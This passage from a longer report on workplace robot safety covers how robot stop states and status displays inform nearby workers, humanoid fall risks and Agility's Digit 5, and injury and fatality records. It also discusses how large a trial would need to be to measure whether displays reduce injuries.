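| Power isolated and locked | Stored energy, such as a raised load | Repair it, if she has the training |
| Emergency stop | Someone resets the stop and gives a start command | Help a person in danger, but not begin repairs |
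| Protective stop | The sensors no longer detect an obstacle | Keep out of its path |
| Paused | An operator presses "resume", perhaps in another room | Contact the operator before touching it |
| Waiting for input | Someone loads a part or closes a door | Finish the step from outside its reach |
| Software failure | Hard to predict | Keep clear and call a technician |

A worker who pulls a pallet out of a stopped robot's path can cause the robot to start moving again, because she has removed the reason for its protective stop. She may be standing in its path herself. The robot should then detect her instead of the pallet, but many mobile robots detect people with a laser that scans one flat plane near the floor, and the laser can miss an arm reaching in above that plane.

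In a safety-rated monitored stop, as InMotion's *Cobot Safety* describes it, the robot halts when someone enters its area and resumes when they leave. Workers loading parts don't have to press a button each time, but someone who steps out to fetch a tool can return to a moving arm. A restart interlock prevents this by keeping the machine still until somebody gives a deliberate command. ISO 10218-2 covers restart interlocks, unexpected start-up and status indications, according to iTeh Standards.

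A lamp that means only "stopped" does little to help a worker decide whether to reach in, because it doesn't show what would make the robot move again. A robot that "restarts when path clears" looks the same as one that is "stopped until reset", but workers need to behave differently around them. Even a "stopped until reset" message can't replace a lock on the power switch, because the message depends on software that may have failed. A dark display is even less reliable, since the robot may be off or may only have a broken screen.

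### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power makes most wheeled robots safer, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. A humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you," an engineer at a safety firm says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Humanoid makers told the reporter that they knew of no humanoid that had killed or seriously hurt anyone.

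Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is about 1.81 metres tall, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. If its centre of mass dropped by 0.9 metres in a fall, the fall would release

129 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 1,140 joules

The same robot walking at 1.6 metres per second has about 165 joules of kinetic energy. Toppling is the larger danger because it involves seven times as much energy, and the falling robot can hit anyone within about 1.8 metres of its feet, or further away if its arms are up. The separation distance worked out above doesn't allow for this, because ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) excludes risks from "gravity falls".

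Agility Robotics added a safety controller outside an earlier version of its Digit robot, but the robot fell if the two lost contact. The company then put a separate safety computer on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power, whereas a category 0 stop cuts it at once. Digit's motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

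A worker who presses the emergency stop on such a robot should therefore expect it to keep moving for a moment. If the button is on the robot's body, she is also close enough for it to fall on her. A controlled halt works only while the robot can still balance, so it is least dependable after a leg fault. The founder of the German company Neura Robotics told Mint that, in this case, its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself to avoid toppling outwards. Other makers avoid the problem by putting the arms on a heavy wheeled base.

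Until now Agility has kept Digit behind barriers at customers' sites. Digit 5, unveiled on 15 September 2026, is meant to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses sensors and AI to detect people, stops or sits down to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, it moves aside or stands still when a person is further away and may sit when someone comes very close. Sitting lowers its weight in a controlled way, so a fall would release less energy.

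The safety of Agility's robot depends largely on how quickly it recognises someone and how long it takes to sit. A worker who comes round a corner 2 metres away at 1.6 metres per second reaches the robot in 1.25 seconds. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility's promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees as a person turns a corner, but a staged encounter doesn't show how often the robot would miss someone. Agility's chief executive had earlier told the consultancy McKinsey that the company had solved the problem of working safely near people. In September its chief technology officer described the robot's computing hardware as part of a safety case that the company was still building. The first customers are due to get the robot in 2027.

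Kneeling may also be a good state display. The Amazon workers wanted a sign that a robot had detected them, and a humanoid that kneels is much harder to overlook than one that pauses. But Digit 5 also bends down to pick things up near the floor. A worker could see a robot reaching for a box, think it had knelt to let her pass, and walk in front of it just as it stands up.

ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. The draft has reached committee consultation, according to ISO. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. This agrees with Mint's report that the ISO panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. Digit 5 should therefore reach its first customers before the standard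 is final, although Agility is helping to write the standard and can design for the draft.

The scope excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that a remote operator steers at every step, even though that robot could topple just as badly as one that steers itself. A second part will cover how companies install these robots, including many decisions that matter to a nearby worker, such as where the stop buttons go.

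### Permission to press the button

Workers need to know how a stop control works as well as be able to reach it. When a robot arm trapped a Japanese maintenance worker in 1981, his colleagues could not stop it because they didn't know that opening the safety fence would cut its power, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026). The Amazon focus groups asked for training on the robots, particularly whenever a robot's purpose or behaviour changed. That training should include pressing the actual button, because people remember what they have done and an employer could time them. It should also cover what not to touch, since freeing a stuck robot may be riskier for a bystander than leaving it alone.

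Workers also need to believe they are allowed to press the stop button. A stop delays deliveries immediately and everyone can see who caused it, but nobody sees the accident it prevented. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a worker who stopped the robot at every alert would look wrong ten times out of eleven. If she has to justify each stop, she may wait too long. It is fairer to judge a stop by whether it was sensible given what she could see at the time.

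Toyota's car factories have long used a system called andon, in which a worker who notices something wrong pulls a cord and a lamp shows the team leader where to go. The line normally keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, and stops only if they haven't solved the problem by then. The worker can therefore ask for help easily, without having to decide alone whether to stop the line.

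The best-known test of the idea took place in Fremont, California, where General Motors closed a car plant in 1982 and reopened it with Toyota two years later. Most of the workforce came from the old plant, where managers had expected the line to keep running. Under the new system, workers could stop the line by pulling a cord, and the plant soon built much better cars. Toyota also changed training, team organisation and job security, so the cord doesn't account for all of the improvement. The improvement was also in quality, so it is weak evidence about injuries. Still, mostly the same workers behaved differently once managers wanted them to report problems.

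Robots could have an equivalent, such as a "call for help" button that slows the robot, keeps it away from people and summons an operator. Workers could press it when they only suspect a problem, and save the emergency stop for immediate danger. The button would suit a robot that keeps dropping boxes, but a robot about to hit someone has to stop by itself.

Amazon assigned two chaperones to each Proteus robot, with clear authority to stop it. The chaperones had no carts to deliver, which removed much of the production pressure. Fraune and Knepper describe no such role for the workers who moved carts around the same robots. They also don't report how often or how quickly the chaperones intervened, so their account doesn't show how well the arrangement worked. A warehouse with 100 robots would need 200 chaperones on every shift, which would be too expensive to be practical. When the chaperones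 leave, the company has to decide who takes over. A remote operator can supervise many robots but may not see a hand under the gripper. A worker in the aisle can see it, but needs a stop control within reach and delivery targets that leave time to use it.

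## Injuries and near misses in shared workplaces

A stop button within reach helps only if somebody sees the danger in time to press it. Many of the worst robot accidents happen when a worker goes in to clear a jam or clean a sensor on a stopped robot and it starts moving again. Injury records of these accidents are brief and rarely include what the robot displayed or what the victim expected it to do next.

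### What injury records show

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the official census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each description. He confirmed 41 deaths, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile robots. In 32 cases (78 per cent), the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power.

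Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in at least 24 of the 41 deaths, or 59 per cent. Of the 17 descriptions that specify the work, 12 mention unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A nearby worker might well do these small jobs rather than wait too long for a technician. The share of deaths involving maintenance rose from 42 per cent in the first half of the period to 73 per cent in the second, but Layne points out that the descriptions also became more detailed, so the increase may not be real.

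The total number of deaths depends on what counts as a robot. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) gives an earlier count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne's count and over a shorter period. Both counts come from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works. The census has no separate code for robots, and Layne thinks his search missed some deaths because it left out terms such as "manipulator" and "AMR".

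Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied injuries that people mostly survive, using the reports that American employers must send to OSHA after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. They found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly breaking legs and feet. They recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

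*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved no more than a week off work. Only 6 per cent of the claims involved mobile robots. In one of these, an employee reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

State displays could not have prevented many of the Ohio injuries. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, accounted for 21 per cent of claims. The robot was off in 28 per cent of the cases where the researchers could tell whether it had power (202 of 724). They classed three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", but their definition includes ordinary work with a robot, such as welding and material handling. This means the finding doesn't show that arms designed to work without fences caused most of the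 injuries.

Claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, which is plausible. But they did not adjust the count for the number of robots or the hours worked near them, so the fall could also reflect changes in employment or in how workplaces used robots.

Accidents caused by unexpected movement are harder to count than maintenance accidents because they depend on what the victim expected. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006. In most of those that involved robots, the worker was inside the robot's working area and did not expect it to move. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents in South Korea. Maintenance accounted for 43 per cent and installation or preparation for 11 per cent. The remaining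 46 per cent happened during operation, typically while someone was doing something unusual, such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including "access to dangerous places or parts". This label covers both people who knew that the robot could start and people who thought it was off. A clear display might help those who thought it was off, but the others already had the information.

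### Three deaths and what the victims could see

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. According to the Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), the truck had detected an obstacle, stopped with its forks raised and sounded an alarm. The obstacle was probably a strip of pallet plastic caught on the forks. Investigators think the man bent or knelt under the forks, where the sensors could not detect him, to remove the plastic. Once it was gone, the truck resumed its task and lowered the forks onto him.

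The worker could see that the truck had stopped, and the alarm indicated an obstacle, but neither showed that the truck would restart as soon as he removed the obstacle. The manufacturer's manual included an instruction to press the emergency stop first, and signs on the truck warned against standing under raised forks. A message such as "restarts when obstacle clears: press stop first" would have given him the information when he needed it.

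But plastic strips often set off these alarms, and he had worked there for about a year, so he may have known the rule and skipped it before without harm. A truck that waited for a manual restart after every obstacle would probably have protected him whether or not he knew the rule. The Washington State FACE Program recommended refresher training and spot checks. These may lead more workers to follow the rule, but they still rely on workers to follow it.

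Six months later, a robot killed a 20-year-old temporary worker at Ajin USA, a car parts factory in Alabama. The assembly line had stopped, and she and three colleagues went into a robot cell to clear a sensor fault. The robot then "restarted abruptly", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). According to The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023), prosecutors said the machinery still had power because nobody had carried out the lockout procedure. The company pleaded guilty in 2020.

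The four workers could see that the line had stopped and knew about the fault, but a stationary robot looks the same with its power on or off. A "robot under power" sign at the entrance might have made them turn back, but only if all four had read it and someone had the authority to do the lockout. Locking the power switch off would have protected them even if they had misunderstood the robot's state.

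The third death, at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea in November 2023, is harder to judge. The victim worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly, CBS News (2023) reports. Its arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. Police said early evidence pointed to human error more than to a problem with the machine, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. A poor display could still have contributed, since misreading a robot's state is also a human error.

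Some tests require a robot to have power, so a technician can't keep the power locked off throughout the job. A display of the robot's next movement could help, particularly if the robot also moved slowly and stopped when the technician released a handheld switch. If the robot moved at full speed, the technician might see the warning but not have time to get away.

Some accidents leave no time for a warning. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a demolition-robot operator who bumped his remote control against the machine, which then moved and pinned him to a wall. An alert can still matter after an impact. Layne writes that in the first known robot death in the United States, in 1979, a robot's arm struck a worker and continued its task, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. An alarm might have brought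 help sooner, although it might not have saved him.

### Robot adoption and injury rates

EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* summarises a study by the economist Rania Gihleb and colleagues that addresses how many injuries robots prevent, which accident cases can't show. Using American workplace data from 2005 to 2011, they found that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. In Germany, greater exposure to robots was associated with a 4 per cent fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5 per cent fall in disability.

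The most likely explanation is that robots took over dangerous or strenuous tasks. A worker who no longer lifts hot castings avoids burns and back injuries even if the robot beside her has no status lamps. The study therefore supports automation in general but not any particular way of showing a robot's state.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, found that Amazon warehouses with robots had about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones, but about 77 per cent more of the less severe kind. Robots can spare workers heavy lifting and long walks, but they can also bring goods faster and make the work more repetitive. If a warehouse started with 100 injuries of each kind, it would end up with about 60 severe and 177 less severe ones, so the company could truthfully report fewer severe injuries while its workers reported more injuries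 overall.

Neither study can isolate the effect of transparency, because companies that install robots change many things at once. They may add fences, limit speeds, separate walkways, retrain staff and raise hourly targets. Newer robots often have better sensors as well as better displays. Suresh and colleagues cite research from developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years of robot use and later fell. Researchers who compare plants at different stages could therefore credit a display with a drop in injuries that came from experience.

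A better comparison would change only the display. A manufacturer could send a new light pattern to robots at half its customers' sites, chosen at random, and update the rest a year later. Speed limits, safety software and delivery targets would have to stay the same in both groups. The company could then compare injuries during that year without estimating the effect of fences or faster work.

### Driverless trucks in Western Australian mines

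Iron ore mines in Western Australia have used driverless haul trucks since the late 2000s, so they have longer experience with large autonomous machines than most warehouses. Lamps on each truck show whether it is running autonomously or under manual control. Drivers of other vehicles in the area have a screen in the cab that shows nearby trucks and their planned routes.

A mode lamp can be accurate and still not give nearby workers enough information. In August 2014, a driverless truck turned across the path of a manned water cart, and the two collided. The state regulator's incident report listed as one of the causes that the cart's driver did not know the truck's assigned route. A lamp showing "autonomous" would not have helped him predict the turn, but a screen showing the route could have, if he had looked at it early enough and the map had matched the road.

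Other collisions have nothing to do with what people understood. In February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine hit another driverless truck that was parked. A report that counts this collision together with one in which people's understanding mattered, as "autonomous truck incidents", is of little use for judging displays.

These mines are also hard to compare with conventional ones. A driverless truck has no driver to injure, and mines restrict who may enter its area, train the drivers who do, and use a control system to assign routes and permissions. If injuries fall after a mine removes the truck drivers, much of the improvement may come from exposing fewer people. To judge the screens, a regulator would need the number of encounters between driverless trucks and other vehicles as well as the number of collisions and near misses, because ten near misses in 1,000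 encounters is a much worse record than ten in 100,000.

The lessons for warehouses are also limited. A mine can require every vehicle to carry a screen, but a worker pushing a cart has no cab to mount one in and no free hand to hold one. Showing a machine's route as well as its mode is the practice most likely to work in warehouses.

### Warning lights at blind corners

Warehouse workers face a similar problem where shelves hide approaching traffic. MHW Magazine's *Warehouse automation brings fresh safety challenges as collision risks persist* describes a Sentry Protection Products warning system for blind corners. Sensors monitor both approaches, and the system flashes and sounds an alarm only when they detect movement on both. The company's founder says people stop paying attention to a buzzer that sounds every time anyone passes.

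A calculation shows how much this rule can reduce alerts. Suppose each approach has traffic 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. An alarm that responds to movement on either side would be on for

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent of the time

An alarm that requires movement on both sides would be on for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the time. Both alarms would sound when two parties approach together, if the sensors detect them, but the second would sound far less often overall.

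The founder also reports that some customers became more productive because drivers no longer had to stop at corners that might be clear. This doesn't show that injuries fell, and if drivers come to assume that a dark lamp means they needn't stop, a failed sensor could cause a collision that stopping would have prevented. According to the article, such systems can't replace traffic management, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends keeping pedestrians and vehicles apart where reasonably practicable.

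Researchers could run a field trial of warning lights on corners, forklifts or AMRs, with the lights on one week and off the next, and use cameras to count close encounters throughout. The trial should last long enough for the novelty to wear off. Researchers should also record vehicle speeds at the corner, because drivers may go faster when they get an earlier warning, which would reduce the safety benefit.

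### How large an injury trial would have to be

Counting injuries directly would require a very large trial. Suppose serious injuries occur at a rate of 1 per 1,000 worker-years, where a worker-year is one person working for one year, and a display halves that rate. The usual approximation for the number of worker-years needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the injury rates without and with the display. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. With these rates,

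n = 7.84 × 0.0015 / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

Over about 47,000 worker-years in each group, researchers would expect about 47 serious injuries without the display and 23 or 24 with it. If each warehouse had 500 people working near robots, the trial would need 94 warehouses per group for a year.

A display is unlikely to halve all serious injuries, since it can do little to prevent lifting injuries or those caused by a robot that moves without warning. If it could affect only a third of serious injuries and halved those, the total would fall by a sixth. The table shows how much larger the trial must be to detect smaller effects.

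| Reduction in serious injuries | Worker-years needed per group |
|---|---|
| One half | 47,000 |
| One fifth | 353,000 |
| One sixth | 517,000 |
| One tenth | 1,490,000 |

These figures assume that injuries are independent of one another. Workers at one site share the same floor, managers and robots, so their risks are related. If researchers assign whole warehouses to one group or the other, they have to multiply the sample by

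1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of workers per warehouse and ρ measures how similar their risks are. With 500 workers and an invented ρ of only 0.002, the multiplier is about 2, so the trial would need roughly 94,000 worker-years per group even if the display halved injuries.

A small trial that finds no difference in injuries is weak evidence that a display doesn't work. If the display halved the rate of serious injuries, researchers would expect an average of one serious injury per 1,000 worker-years without it and 0.5 with it. In a trial with 1,000 worker-years in each group, the group with the display could easily have more injuries by chance.

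### What near misses can measure

Near misses are more frequent, so a much smaller trial can detect a change in them. If each worker had one near miss a year and a display halved that rate, the same formula gives about 47 worker-years per group instead of 47,000. If each worker had one a month, it gives about four worker-years. In practice, a trial would need more, because a few workers or one hazardous spot might account for most of the near misses.

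The smaller trial, however, measures near misses rather than injuries. Fewer near misses mean fewer injuries only if the events that disappear could have led to injury. The next table uses invented figures for a warehouse where a light warns people about passing robots but not about reaching under a raised load.

| Type of near miss | Events per year | Chance of serious injury per event | Expected serious injuries per year |
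|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passes too close | 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |
| Worker reaches under a raised load | 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.50 |

If the light halves the first kind of near miss, total near misses fall by 45 per cent, from 1,000 to 550, but expected serious injuries fall by only about 8 per cent, from 0.59 to 0.545 a year. A company that reported only the drop in near misses would greatly exaggerate the benefit. It would learn more by counting each kind separately and giving most weight to near misses that resemble past serious injuries.

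Reports from workers are an unreliable way to count, because a safety campaign can make people report more near misses even as the floor becomes safer. Cameras avoid this if researchers fix the definition in advance. They could record every encounter in which a person and a robot were less than a second from colliding:

time to collision = gap between them / closing speed

A worker and a robot 2 metres apart and closing at 3.2 metres per second would collide in 0.63 seconds, so their encounter would count as a near miss. The definition leaves out a hand under a stationary load because the closing speed is zero until the load drops. Researchers would have to use the video to count those cases separately.

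Protective stops are easy to count because a robot can log them automatically, and engineers can use them to find where people and robots get in each other's way. But not every stop is a near miss, since a robot may also stop for a reflection. The number of stops also falls if engineers shrink the detection zone or workers avoid the aisle. Before crediting a new display with a drop in stops, researchers would have to keep the sensor settings constant and check how often people and robots still met.

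Counting stops can also miss the most dangerous moment. At the bottling plant, the truck stopped correctly for the plastic, and a count would have grouped that stop with all the others that plastic strips had caused. The man was under the forks, where the sensors could not detect him.
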